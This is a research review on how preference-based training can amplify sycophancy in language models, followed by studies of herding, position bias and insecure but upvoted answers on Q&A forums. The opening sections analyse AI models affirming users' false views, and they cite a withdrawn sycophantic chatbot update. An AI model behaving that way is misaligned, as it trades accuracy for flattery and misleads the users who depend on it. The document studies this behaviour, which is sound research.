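Training a policy against a reward model can turn a slight preference among voters into a strong tendency in the policy's answers. The best-studied example is sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as affirming a user's stated or implied view even when this conflicts with accuracy or sound judgement, and measures it as the share of a policy's answers that agree with the user when the user's view is false.

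If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting point, or base policy, the best possible policy is:

optimal policy ∝ base policy × exp(r/β)

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for the inverse of this quantity, so 0.1 here is 10 in their paper.)

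Suppose voters prefer agreeing answers to correcting ones by 55 to 45. The reward model then scores agreeing answers higher by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A base policy that agrees half the time has odds of 1 to 1, which become 7.4 to 1, so it ends up agreeing about 88% of the time. The outcome depends heavily on β and on the starting point:

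| β | Agreement after training, from 50% | Agreement after training, from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% |

The reward model is accurate here, since it reproduces the 55–45 preference exactly. A policy that starts at 50% ends up matching the voters only when β is 1. Giving users the highest-scoring of several answers has a similar effect. If answers differed only in whether they agreed, the best of four would agree 94% of the time, because one agreeing answer among the four would be enough.

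In reality, agreeing answers don't all have the same score, and neither do correcting ones. The theorem of Shapira and colleagues covers this general case. Let p be the share of the base policy's answers that agree, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average values of exp(r/β) among agreeing and correcting answers. Then:

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

When optimisation is weak, sycophancy on a question rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀, meaning that sycophantic answers have the higher average score. When optimisation is strong, a few answers with exceptionally high scores can determine whether sycophancy rises or falls. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base policy almost always gives the same kind of answer, so a policy that is already confident of the facts will change little unless the optimisation is very strong.

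Shapira and colleagues relate the difference in average scores to the votes through a statistic computed from mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing and one correcting answer. For each mixed pair, they take P, the share of voters who prefer the agreeing answer, and convert it into log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). They then average these values to get the statistic. If Bradley–Terry describes the votes correctly, agreeing answers have the higher average score exactly when the statistic is positive. If the formula fits imperfectly, a positive statistic still implies that agreeing answers have the higher average score, as long as it is large enough compared with the error.

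Averaging log-odds gives extra weight to lopsided votes. If 60% of voters prefer the agreeing answer in nine of ten mixed pairs, and 99% prefer the correction in the tenth, the agreeing answers win 54% of all the votes. But the average log-odds of preferring them is −0.09, so weak optimisation would reduce sycophancy. A count of how often voters prefer agreement can therefore wrongly suggest that sycophancy would increase.

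Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false view. They derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing sycophancy, which is β × log(m₁/m₀) when m₁ is larger than m₀ and zero otherwise. In the 55–45 example the penalty is 0.2, which cancels the voters' lean and leaves the policy agreeing half the time, as it did before training. The penalty therefore doesn't reduce the sycophancy that was already there. Applying it also requires reliably detecting, during training, that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees. They did not test the penalty in training, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

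### What remains to be measured

The theorem assumes unlimited votes, a reward model that can fit them freely, and training that reaches the best possible policy. Real training meets none of these conditions, and a policy may also exploit flaws in the reward model that are unrelated to voters' preferences. The theory cannot predict how often reward models favour agreement, or by how much.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per question and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and correcting answers scored higher on the rest. Choosing the best-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on the first group of questions and less common on the second, as the theory predicts.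 The overall effect of training therefore depends on which questions users ask.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer answers that validate what the user has said. They rated how validating each answer was with an AI grader that matched human judgements about 92% of the time. In Arena votes, the preferred answer was more validating in 28% of pairs, less validating in 20%, and equally validating in the rest. Among pairs that differed, voters chose the more validating answer 59% of the time. The figure was the same in Anthropic's data and 52% in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

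These splits are close to the 55–45 in the worked example, but they can't be put directly into the formula, because they include many cases in which the user was right and deserved agreement, and because the answers also differed in other ways. When someone made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the more validating answer led by 23 percentage points on Arena and 3 points in Anthropic's data, but trailed by 2 points in Community Alignment. Checking whether raters agree with one another would not reveal a bias that they all share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about biases that come from shared working conditions.

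Shapira and colleagues suspect that the lean is strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answers, because people who hold a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that shares it. Askers are the judges in Arena votes and thumbs-up ratings, and they also gave some of the feedback behind the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Validating answers have a large lead in the Arena data, which fits this idea, but the three datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and voters. A direct test would have both the askers and other people judge the same pairs of answers.

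## Randomised experiments on how people vote

Answers with high scores tend to attract more upvotes. This may be herding, or the answers may be good and would have done just as well with their scores hidden. Researchers can't tell which from voting records alone, so they randomise the scores or list positions that voters see. Items with a high displayed score or a good position are then no better, on average, than the others.

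### Eight copies of a music market

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website offering 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site for teenagers. Participants could play a song, rate it from one to five stars, and then download it. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site divided the others at random among eight "worlds" and also showed them how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads, so the same songs competed eight separate times.

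Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group that saw no counts. In all eight worlds where people saw counts, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than in that group. Which songs became hits also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

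The researchers ran the experiment twice, with different layouts. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid, randomly arranged for each participant. A song's download count could not affect its position, so seeing the counts caused the greater inequality. In the second, the songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, much like answers on a forum. Inequality and unpredictability both increased. This layout combined the counts with a ranking, so position bias may explain some or all of the increase. Burghardt and colleagues note that position had a much larger role in later models of the same data than in the original analysis.

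A later run with 2,930 participants from quite different backgrounds produced similar results. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) also describes a follow-up in which Salganik and Watts showed participants an inverted popularity ranking. Over time, the items falsely shown as popular became popular.

There is no correct answer to which song is best. "Quality" here means what people like when they can't see what others like, so the results show that visible counts can distort a measure of taste, but not whether a crowd would hold on to a false answer that its members could check.

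### Guesses made in sight of other guesses

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six questions with known numerical answers, such as how many murders were registered in Switzerland in 2006. The students worked in groups of twelve, each alone in a cubicle, and estimated each answer five times in a row. They earned money for each estimate within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones. Between rounds, they saw nothing about the other estimates on two questions, the group's average on another two, and a chart of everyone's earlier estimates on the remaining two.

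The ordinary average was inaccurate even before the students saw each other's guesses, because a few guesses were far too high. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the mean of the first estimates was 2,644. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so gives less weight to huge ones, was 132. Lorenz and colleagues therefore analysed the logarithms of the guesses.

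When students could see other estimates, the diversity of the group's estimates fell sharply, but its collective error did not fall significantly. By the identity that explains Galton's ox, the average individual error must then have fallen, so the typical student learned something from the others. But the group's answers became a less useful guide for an outsider. The researchers sorted each group's twelve estimates and scored it from 6, if the truth lay between the middle two, down to 0, if the truth lay outside the whole range. Seeing other estimates lowered this score by about one point. The students also became more confident, although the group was no more accurate.

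The collective error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to the questions they used. The displayed average was usually too high and the geometric mean was too low, so drifting towards the average also brought the group closer to the truth. With other questions, the same drift might have increased the error.

*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) presents a model that reproduces the Zurich results, and concludes that the effect of social influence depends on how diverse and how accurate the group was to begin with. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reached a similar view in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), after reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 participants. The Zurich experiment therefore does not show that seeing other people's opinions always makes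 a crowd less accurate.

### A random first vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), tested voting on a live news discussion site that they could not name for legal reasons. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive an upvote, a downvote or, as a control, no vote. According to UPI (2013), users viewed the comments more than 10 million times and rated them 308,515 times, or about three ratings per comment.

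The first person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first viewer of an untreated comment. Users did not downvote these comments more often to correct the false vote, so the advantage lasted. MIT News reported that the comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating.

A comment that started with a downvote drew more downvotes, but it also drew more upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting an unfair judgement. The two reactions cancelled out, leaving no significant effect on the final rating. Duncan Watts, a co-author of the music experiment, suggested to MIT News that this difference between upvotes and downvotes would be easier to understand if the site's users were generally inclined to upvote.

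An early upvote could raise the final rating by changing people's opinions or by changing which people vote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could examine this because it observed the same users many times. The artificial votes attracted attention and more voting, but the team found little sign that they attracted a different kind of voter. The proportion of upvotes did change within groups of similar users. Taylor concludes that changed opinions account for at least a significant part of the effect.

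Herding also varied by subject, appearing in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or a category called "fun". The IT result is only weak evidence that readers of a programming forum are less easily swayed, because people commenting on technology news are not usually choosing between pieces of code, and failing to detect herding does not show that there was none.

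The percentages can also make the effects seem larger than they are. Fewer than one view in thirty led to a rating, so if first viewers voted about as often as later ones, a 32% increase would mean at most about one extra upvote per hundred first viewers. An early vote could decide a close vote between two answers but would be unlikely to overturn a lead of 40 to 12.

### Random votes on Reddit

Reddit ranks posts partly by score, so a vote can change where a post appears as well as the number beside it. Between September 2013 and January 2014, Glenski and Weninger ran a program that picked the newest post every two minutes and gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with equal probability. It cast the vote after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the program recorded the score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*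 (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) first reported the results for 93,019 posts, and the 2016 paper added a parallel experiment on comments.

| Artificial first vote | Effect on a post's average final score | Effect on a comment's average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote | 11.02% higher | No significant change |
| Downvote | 5.15% lower | 37.4% lower |

The extra upvote also made a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of at least 2,000. The results for posts agree with Muchnik and colleagues' finding that one early upvote can have a lasting effect, although the effect was smaller here. The results for comments were almost the reverse of theirs, with no clear effect of upvotes on the average score but a large effect of downvotes.

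Glenski and Weninger think visibility explains the difference. The site that Muchnik and colleagues studied showed comments in chronological order, so users could still see an unfairly downvoted comment and correct its score. Reddit displays only the top 200 comments by default, so in a long thread a single downvote may be enough to hide a new comment from users who would have corrected its score. This explanation is plausible, but Glenski and Weninger could not test it because they did not record each comment's position in the thread.

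The comment results call for more caution than the post results, for two reasons. First, Reddit scores are extremely uneven. Most comments received no votes, while a few scored in the thousands and strongly influenced the averages. Rank-based tests, which are less sensitive to these extremes, did detect a difference between upvoted comments and the control group. Second, the group sizes are odd. With equal probabilities, each group should have contained about 32,160 comments, give or take a few hundred, but the upvoted group had 35,704 and the control group 28,952. A gap that large can't be chance, so the groups may have lost comments at different rates, or the assignment may not have worked as intended. The post groups show no such imbalance.

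### Real answers with invented scores

Burghardt and colleagues' *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* describes the experiment closest to a question-and-answer forum. The researchers took questions from a Stack Exchange site for people learning English and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker read ten questions and chose the most correct answer to each. Each question appeared with either its two oldest answers or its eight oldest.

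In one condition, the workers saw the answers in random order without scores. In the other, each answer had a score, and the highest-scoring answer came first. The researchers told workers that a score was the number of people who had chosen that answer before, but they had drawn the scores at random for each worker, from 0 to 100 when there were two answers and from 0 to 25 when there were eight. The order was therefore random in both conditions. After discarding incomplete and garbled records, the researchers had data from 270 workers in the first condition and 228 in the second.

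If position and scores had no effect, the top half of the list would have received 50% of the choices. When workers saw invented scores, it received 58% with two answers and 68% with eight. Without scores, workers still favoured the top of a list of eight, but by less. With two answers and no scores, they chose the second more often than the first, which the researchers could not explain.

When Burghardt and colleagues compared answers in the same position, they found no statistically significant relationship between an answer's score and the chance that a worker chose it. A top answer with a score of 90 was chosen about as often as a top answer with a score of 60. They concluded that displayed popularity has a negligible effect of its own but makes position bias stronger.

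The researchers also tracked the workers' mouse movements as a rough measure of attention. When scores were visible, workers moved the mouse over the lower answers about 5% less often. Workers were more likely to choose answers they had spent more time on. But with eight answers, a model based on attention alone predicted less position bias than the researchers observed. Some workers may have trusted the top answer because they believed others had chosen it.

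Content still influenced the choices. The researchers averaged each answer's popularity over all the positions it appeared in, then compared the results for the two oldest answers to each question when shown as a pair and when shown among eight. The correlation was 0.74 with scores and 0.58 without them, so workers tended to like the same answers in both settings.

The team also compared the workers with real voters on Stack Exchange's non-technical sites. When two answers were visible, the top one received a nearly identical share of votes in both groups, even though the real sites ranked answers by score and the experiment ordered them arbitrarily. Burghardt and colleagues see this as a sign that position contributes more than quality to an answer's popularity. The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion, because real voters might have reached the same percentage by caring less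 about position and more about quality. When eight answers were visible, real voters favoured the top one more than the workers did, which would be expected if the top answers on the real sites were somewhat better.

### The 2009 change to tied answers

A change to Stack Exchange's software provided evidence from people who were voting for their own reasons. Until August 2009, the site listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest. After that, it listed them in random order. Burghardt and colleagues used the change as a natural experiment, meaning an event outside the researchers' control that changes conditions much as an experimenter would.

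The study looked at votes for one of two answers that had the same score at the time, excluding questions with an accepted answer. Because the scores were equal, neither answer looked more popular, so the change affected only their position. Most of the evidence came from Stack Overflow, with about 200,000 votes from before the change and 2.8 million from after it.

The effect grew with the number of answers on the page. With 15 answers, voters chose the older of the two tied answers about 45% of the time when it always came first, and about 35% of the time when the order was random. The "up to 30%" figure comes from this comparison, since 45 is nearly 30% more than 35. But a random order still puts the older answer first half the time. If voters chose it 45% of the time when it was first and 35% of the time overall, they must have chosen it about 25% of the time when it was second, so placing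 it first almost doubled its share.

In 2010, Oktay, Taylor and Jensen analysed the same change and found no significant position bias. According to Burghardt and colleagues, that analysis apparently pooled all the data. Pooling could hide the effect, because most questions have only a few answers and position matters less for those. Comparing votes before and after a date can also pick up other changes on a growing site. Burghardt and colleagues got similar results when they limited the data to the six months on either side, which makes it less likely that such changes explain their findings.

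### How a worse answer can stay on top

A bias of a few percentage points can have a lasting effect if a site keeps ranking answers by the biased votes. Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, worked out when this happens. They asked about 1,800 Mechanical Turk workers questions with objective answers, such as how many dots were in a picture. A third of the workers wrote their own guesses. The others chose between two randomly generated answers, one above the other, and half of these workers saw a label calling the first answer the most popular. Workers chose the first answer 52% of the time without the label and 59% with it.

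The researchers fitted a model with three kinds of choice. A fraction r of the time, people pick at random. Otherwise, they take the first answer regardless of its quality with probability p. The rest of the time they judge for themselves, and s is the chance that their own judgement favours the first answer:

P(choose the first answer) = r/2 + (1 − r) × [p + (1 − p) × s]

The label seems to have reduced random guessing, with r falling from 0.28 to 0.08, but made people more inclined to accept the first answer, with p rising from 0.05 to 0.21. This trade-off is bad for a vote count because random choices split evenly between the two answers, while automatic choices of the first answer all go to the one already ahead.

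The following figures come from putting the values for the labelled condition into the formula:

| People who prefer the better answer when they judge for themselves | Its share of new votes if listed first | Its share of new votes if listed second |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 63% | 44% |
| 60% | 67% | 48% |
| 70% | 74% | 55% |
| 80% | 81% | 62% |

If 70% of people would prefer the better answer on their own judgement, it gains votes faster than its rival even when it is in second place, and will eventually overtake it. If only 60% would, it receives less than half the new votes while it is second, so its rival's lead tends to grow. The threshold for s, the better answer's support among people who judge for themselves, is 1/(2(1 − p)), or about 63% when p is 0.21. In simulations with similar values, the worse answer could still be first after 20,000 votes, particularly if it was posted earlier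 and so started a few votes ahead.

This differs from an informational cascade because most voters in the model still use their own judgement. The simulations also match the pattern in the music market, where clearly good songs did well, clearly bad songs did badly, and the rest were unpredictable. However, the threshold comes from a task in which workers, paid 50 cents in total, chose between two answers about pictures of dots. The formula may apply to forums, but there is no reason to expect the same value of p.

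### Does the number matter, or the position?

Muchnik and colleagues found that one displayed vote changes how people vote. Burghardt and colleagues found that the size of a displayed score hardly matters once position is taken into account. This second finding doesn't cover whether showing scores at all affects voting, so the two conflict less than they seem to.

In the experiment with invented scores, the top answer always had the highest score. Comparing top answers with each other therefore shows whether a large score attracts more votes than a moderate one, but not whether workers chose the top answer because it was first or because it had a higher score than the others. The researchers acknowledge that they did not fully separate score from position, though they mention early results from a further experiment that pointed the same way. Comparing their two conditions is more informative.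 With two answers, workers leaned towards the second when they saw no scores, but 58% chose the first when they saw scores. The answers were in random order in both conditions, so displaying the scores must have caused the shift. In the 2020 experiment, the layout was identical in both conditions, and the label alone added seven percentage points.

Votes did not change the order of comments on the site used by Muchnik and colleagues, so position could not have caused the effect. In the first layout of the music market, the order of songs did not depend on download counts either, yet showing the counts still made the results more unequal. Visible popularity can therefore influence people even when it does not determine the order of items.

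The tasks also differed, in that workers in the Burghardt experiment had to choose one answer to every question, while users of the news site could ignore a comment, and usually did. An early upvote on the site could persuade someone to vote who otherwise wouldn't have, which can't happen when everyone has to choose. The comments were often about politics or business, where opinions differ, whereas the workers were looking for the most correct answer about English usage. Burghardt and colleagues also had only about 600 choices between two scored answers and about 1,700 among eight, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as one extra vote in every hundred views.

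Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, estimated the effects of position and vote counts in a single setting. They showed Mechanical Turk workers a list of 100 science stories and asked them to vote for the interesting ones. Only some workers saw earlier vote counts. A story at the top received about five times as much attention as one in the middle. Vote counts affected a story's popularity about half as much as its position or its content did. Workers who opened the full article voted for it 50% of the time without counts and 66% of the time with them. Showing the counts also reduced the effort workers spent evaluating stories without making their recommendations worse.

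A forum that sorts by score combines the two influences. The size of each matters most to someone trying to correct the vote totals, as methods such as Counterfactual Voting Adjustment do. If a developer uses raw vote scores as labels, either influence can cause an accident of timing to be recorded as a preference.

### What carries over to expert communities

Most of the participants in these experiments were teenagers, students, news readers or people earning small sums for quick tasks. An experienced programmer who has just run two pieces of code knows more about what they are judging and may care more about the result. Lorenz and colleagues found that the harmful effects of social influence were less severe on easier questions and among people more confident in their answers. This gives some reason to expect less herding among experts, provided their confidence is justified.

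The 2009 ordering change is the main exception, because the voters there were Stack Overflow's own users. It shows that people with technical knowledge are also subject to position bias. But the analysis covered only answers with equal scores, and many of those pairs may have been about equally good, in which case voters lost little by choosing the first. The result would be more worrying if position had the same effect when one answer was clearly wrong, but the data contain no expert labels with which to test this.

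Only the estimation experiment and the 2020 experiment had objectively correct answers. In the others, researchers either defined quality as popularity under fairer conditions or did not measure it. The experiments show that scores and positions affect votes, but not how often a forum's top answer is wrong as a result.

Expert forums also show information that these experiments left out. *Votes as Social Judgement* (2020) lists the answerer's reputation, along with answer order and earlier votes, among the signals on a Stack Exchange page that may bias voters. A well-known answerer's name could mislead readers, but it could also be good evidence if that person is usually right.

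*Good Question!* (2026) describes a later, preregistered experiment that gave random upvotes to questions on Stack Overflow. Each upvote gave the asker 10 reputation points, in a sample where the median user had only 15. It also changed how prominently the site displayed the question. Each random upvote therefore both rewarded the asker and attracted readers, and finding out which of these mattered would require an experiment that did one without the other.

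## What voting records show about popularity and correctness

Experiments show that a displayed score or a place at the top of the page can attract votes. To test whether high-scoring answers are better, researchers need voting records from real sites and a second judgement to compare them with, such as the asker's choice or an expert label. Few studies have both, so much of the evidence is indirect.

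### Where votes agree with other judgements

The asker's choice of an accepted answer is the easiest second judgement to obtain. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, analysed records from 250 Stack Exchange communities with 23 million votes. Voters tended to favour the answer that the asker would later accept, even after the researchers allowed for its position and length. But the correlation between an answer's score and its acceptance was only 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, one measure accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Agreement within a single thread may be closer, because scores also depend on how many people read each question, which doesn't affect which answer the asker prefers.

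Acceptance is itself a weak standard of correctness. Askers usually ask because they don't know the answer, and Burghardt and colleagues found that askers' choices depended even more on an answer's position and relative length than voters' choices did. They suggest that votes may be the better standard. They also describe a 2008 study of Yahoo! Answers by Lada Adamic and colleagues, in which an answer's length and the number of competing answers were the best predictors of the asker's choice.

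Some evidence from Reddit is more favourable to votes. Horne, Adalı and Sikdar (2017), in *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions*, compared comments in the top tenth by score with those in the bottom half, using comments posted in 11 Reddit communities in 2013. In all 11, the high-scoring comments were closer in meaning to the post they replied to. In three communities about science and history, they also used more objective language. Voters therefore seem to reward comments that stay on the subject and, in some communities, comments that sound factual. However, the researchers measured relevance by comparing the rarest words in the comment and the post, so a false answer could be rated as relevant as a true one.

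Horne and colleagues also looked at flairs, the labels that some communities display beside a user's name. In expert communities, moderators award them for knowledge of a subject after a strict application process. At most about 6% of users in any community had a flair, yet these users often wrote the top comment. Voters may be recognising expertise, but the label itself may also attract votes, since comments by users with flairs also did well where users had chosen their own. A user's record of high-scoring comments, which readers don't see beside the name, made little difference.

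*Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) describes an online game called GuessTheKarma, which Glenski and colleagues used to collect preferences between 400 pairs of images from Reddit. Players saw no scores or rankings, and the images' Reddit scores were poor predictors of which ones they preferred. These preferences were matters of taste, and voters may do better when they can test an answer.

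### Insecure code with high scores

Computer security is a clearer test, because specialists have published rules for what counts as a flaw. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) applied such rules to Stack Overflow answers about the programming language Java.

The researchers first used software to find 25,855 pieces of code that seemed to involve security. To get a manageable sample, they kept only the 8,690 that appeared in similar form at least twice, and read each one. They classified code as insecure if it broke any rule on their list, for example by accepting every website's security certificate without checking it, protecting passwords with the outdated MD5 algorithm, or using a fixed encryption key written into the program. Code that used a security function without breaking a rule counted as secure. An answer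 counted as insecure if it contained any insecure piece of code.

Of the 1,429 answers with relevant code, 644 (45%) were insecure. These had an average vote score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure answers. The gap appeared in every category, though its size varied:

| Purpose of the code | Share of answers that were insecure | Average score, secure answers | Average score, insecure answers |
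|---|---|---|---|
| Secure web connections | 70% | 7 | 18 |
| Encryption with one shared key | 46% | 5 | 7 |
| Encryption with a public and a private key | 6% | 5 | 8 |
| Hashing (turning data into a fixed-length code) | 29% | 5 | 14 |
| Random numbers | 48% | 1 | 21 |

Chen and colleagues compared the ranks of the scores, which limits the effect of extreme values, and found no significant difference overall between secure and insecure answers (p = 0.97). The only category with a significant difference was random numbers, which had about 30 answers. The average scores suggest that voters preferred insecure code, but a few very popular answers can raise an average a lot. A reader could probably learn almost nothing from an answer's score about whether its code was secure.

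Acceptance was no more useful as a sign of whether an answer was secure. Of the 536 accepted answers, 45% were insecure, the same proportion as in the whole sample. Askers had accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones.

Answers from users with high reputations were somewhat more likely to be secure. Stack Overflow gives "trusted user" status to people with at least 20,000 reputation points, and 71 of their 208 answers (34%) were insecure. (The paper's introduction gives a slightly different figure, 26 of 72, or 36%.) By subtraction, about 47% of everyone else's answers were insecure. Chen and colleagues suggest that reputation was not a better guide because many trusted users had earned their points in other areas of programming.

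### What views and age can explain

Pages with insecure answers averaged about 36,600 views, compared with 18,700 for pages with secure ones. More readers usually means more votes. If scores rose in proportion to views, a secure answer with a score of 5 would have reached about 10 with the larger audience, so views could explain roughly half of the gap between 5 and 14. The study also compared answers to different questions, some of which were much more popular than others. Preference pairs compare answers to the same question, so the study can't show how often the insecure answer in a pair would be labeled as preferred.

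Insecure answers were also slightly older, so they had had more time to collect votes. In a random pair of one secure and one insecure answer, the secure one would be newer about 53% or 54% of the time.

Age also matters because security standards change. The sample had 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009, and most used an old version of the standard for secure connections, code that trusted every certificate, or MD5. Chen and colleagues say these weaknesses came to light in 2011 and 2012. Earlier voters may have judged sensibly by what was known then, but their upvotes stayed on the page. But newer answers were not much better. At least 41% of the answers were insecure in every year, and the number that recommended MD5 peaked in 2014.

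Corrections can also arrive too late to change the ranking. One asker wanted a fast, simple way to encrypt text in Java and in 2011 accepted an answer that used DES, an insecure method. Commenters later pointed out the weakness, and someone posted a secure answer in 2013. Of the 32 copies in the largest group of near-identical insecure code, all dealing with secure web connections, 25 had no such warning. One of the others included a warning in the answer, and six had comments about the flaw.

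The 45% figure doesn't apply to Stack Overflow as a whole, because the sample contains only repeatedly posted code in one language and on one subject. But the study does show a kind of error that voters are likely to miss. A programmer whose connection fails with an error message can get rid of the message by switching off the certificate check. The code runs, the asker is satisfied, and other people with the same problem have a reason to upvote the answer. The harm comes later and often falls on someone else. In earlier research that Chen and colleagues cite, Fischer and colleagues found insecure code from Stack Overflow in 196,403 Android apps.

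### What voters rely on when there are many answers

Voters can miss a flaw in an answer they read carefully, and they may not read every answer. For each vote, Burghardt and colleagues recorded the features of the available answers just before the vote, including position on the page, score, length, age, links, readability and the author's reputation. They scaled the features from 0 to 1 and fitted a model to predict which answer would get the vote. They did this separately for each number of answers from two to 20.

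The two most important features were an answer's position and its share of the total words in all the answers to a question. If one answer has 300 words and its only rival has 100, the first has a word share of 75%. Voters favoured answers with a high word share, but once the model accounted for that share, extra words made a vote slightly less likely. This suggests that an answer benefits from taking up more of the screen than its rivals. Links, readability and the author's reputation mattered little.

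Position and word share became more important as the number of answers grew, and votes became easier to predict. The researchers' preferred explanation is that people faced with a long list stop evaluating every answer and use shortcuts. Voters did not increasingly favour the newest answers, as they should have if later answers were improving on earlier ones. The researchers could not rule out that people who vote late, when a page already has many answers, are a less careful group.

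The top answer may also get more votes partly because it is better. A list of 15 answers probably has a wider range of quality than a list of two, which could make position a better predictor even if everyone read every answer. The 2009 ordering change is stronger evidence that position itself matters, because it altered the order of answers with equal scores.

Voters were also more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, and the difference grew with the number of answers. Accepting an answer doesn't change what it says, so some voters were probably using the asker's choice as a shortcut. That choice depends heavily on position and word share, and it can add votes to the score that other readers take as the crowd's judgement.

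### Separating bias from quality with an instrumental variable

Suppose answers by people with gold badges get more votes. The badge may impress voters, or people who earn badges may write better answers. An ordinary regression, which measures how votes vary with badges, can't separate these two explanations because it doesn't include a direct measure of the author's ability.

Dev and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a tool from economics, to get around this problem. An instrumental variable affects the suspected cause but can affect the outcome only through that cause. For example, economists who want to know whether education raises earnings have used the distance between a person's home and the nearest college. Living nearby makes people more likely to attend, and if it has no other connection with their earnings, the extra earnings of those who live nearby must come from education.

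For badges, the instrument was the popularity of the questions that an author had answered in the past. Two equally able people may earn different numbers of badges because one of them happened to answer questions that attracted more readers. The estimate then takes three steps:

1. For each answer, add up the views, comments and other activity on the questions its author had answered before.
2. Use these totals to predict how many badges the author had.
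3. Measure how votes on the new answer vary with the predicted number of badges instead of the actual number.

If past popularity is unrelated to ability, the predicted number of badges is too, and any remaining connection with votes comes from the badges themselves. The researchers also ran versions that accounted for the current question's popularity.

They applied the method to three Stack Exchange sites, on English, mathematics and computer use. The effect of gold badges was 1.6 to 2.2 times as large as in ordinary regression, while reputation points had little effect. This is compatible with Burghardt and colleagues' finding that reputation, measured in points, mattered little. A gold badge is rarer and may be easier to notice.

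The effect on a single answer is still modest. On the mathematics site, the coefficients imply that an answer with a score of 10 would get about one more point if its author had one gold badge instead of none.

The method depends on an assumption that nobody can test directly. It could fail if people who answer popular questions have a talent for choosing questions or explaining things to a wide audience, because they would bring that talent to their next answer too. The estimates for the mathematics site also varied much more than they should have if every measure of past popularity met the assumption and the effect were the same for everyone. Used separately, the five measures gave estimates of about 11% to 18% for the effect of a first gold badge on the score plus one, while using all five together gave an estimate of about 10%.

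### Early votes and position in the same records

Early votes pose a similar problem, since a good answer tends to attract votes both early and late. Early votes also determine an answer's position, so Dev and colleagues jointly estimated the effects of early votes and position on later votes. For each question, they treated the first 5% to 30% of all votes on its answers as early.

The researchers used two instrumental variables, the time between the question and the answer, and whether the answer arrived first, second or later. An answer posted quickly has more time to collect early votes. They argued that after this early period, the answer's speed would matter only through the votes and position it had gained.

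Ordinary regression overestimated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and underestimated the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9. If these estimates are right, around half of what looks like herding in voting records has other causes, chiefly the quality that both early and late voters see in an answer. This supports using votes to measure quality. However, position affects votes more than ordinary regression suggested, which weakens the case for votes and agrees with the experiment that gave real answers invented scores.

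The instruments may not be fully independent of quality. Burghardt and colleagues cite a finding by Anderson and colleagues that early answers on Stack Overflow tend to come from users with higher reputations. If these users also write better answers, arrival order is related to quality. Dev and colleagues included the answerer's reputation in the model to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that it measures expertise imperfectly. They also excluded Stack Overflow because it was so much larger than the other sites, so their estimates may not apply to it.

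### Who votes, and on what

Many answers have no competing answer or no votes. In the records that Burghardt and colleagues used, which end in 2014, about 10% of questions had no answer and 42% had only one. A preference pair requires two answers, so only about half of the questions could provide one. On technical sites, 22% of answers had no votes.

A low score may therefore mean that few people looked. Dev and colleagues cite a study by Eric Gilbert, who found that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone posted them. They also cite work by Glenski and colleagues showing that most Reddit users vote on articles without reading them.

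Participation also changes over time. In Chen and colleagues' sample, the number of Java security answers rose every year until 2014 and fell from 2015 to 2017. They suggest that Stack Overflow users had by then answered most of the common questions. The decline began years before programmers could ask chatbots instead.

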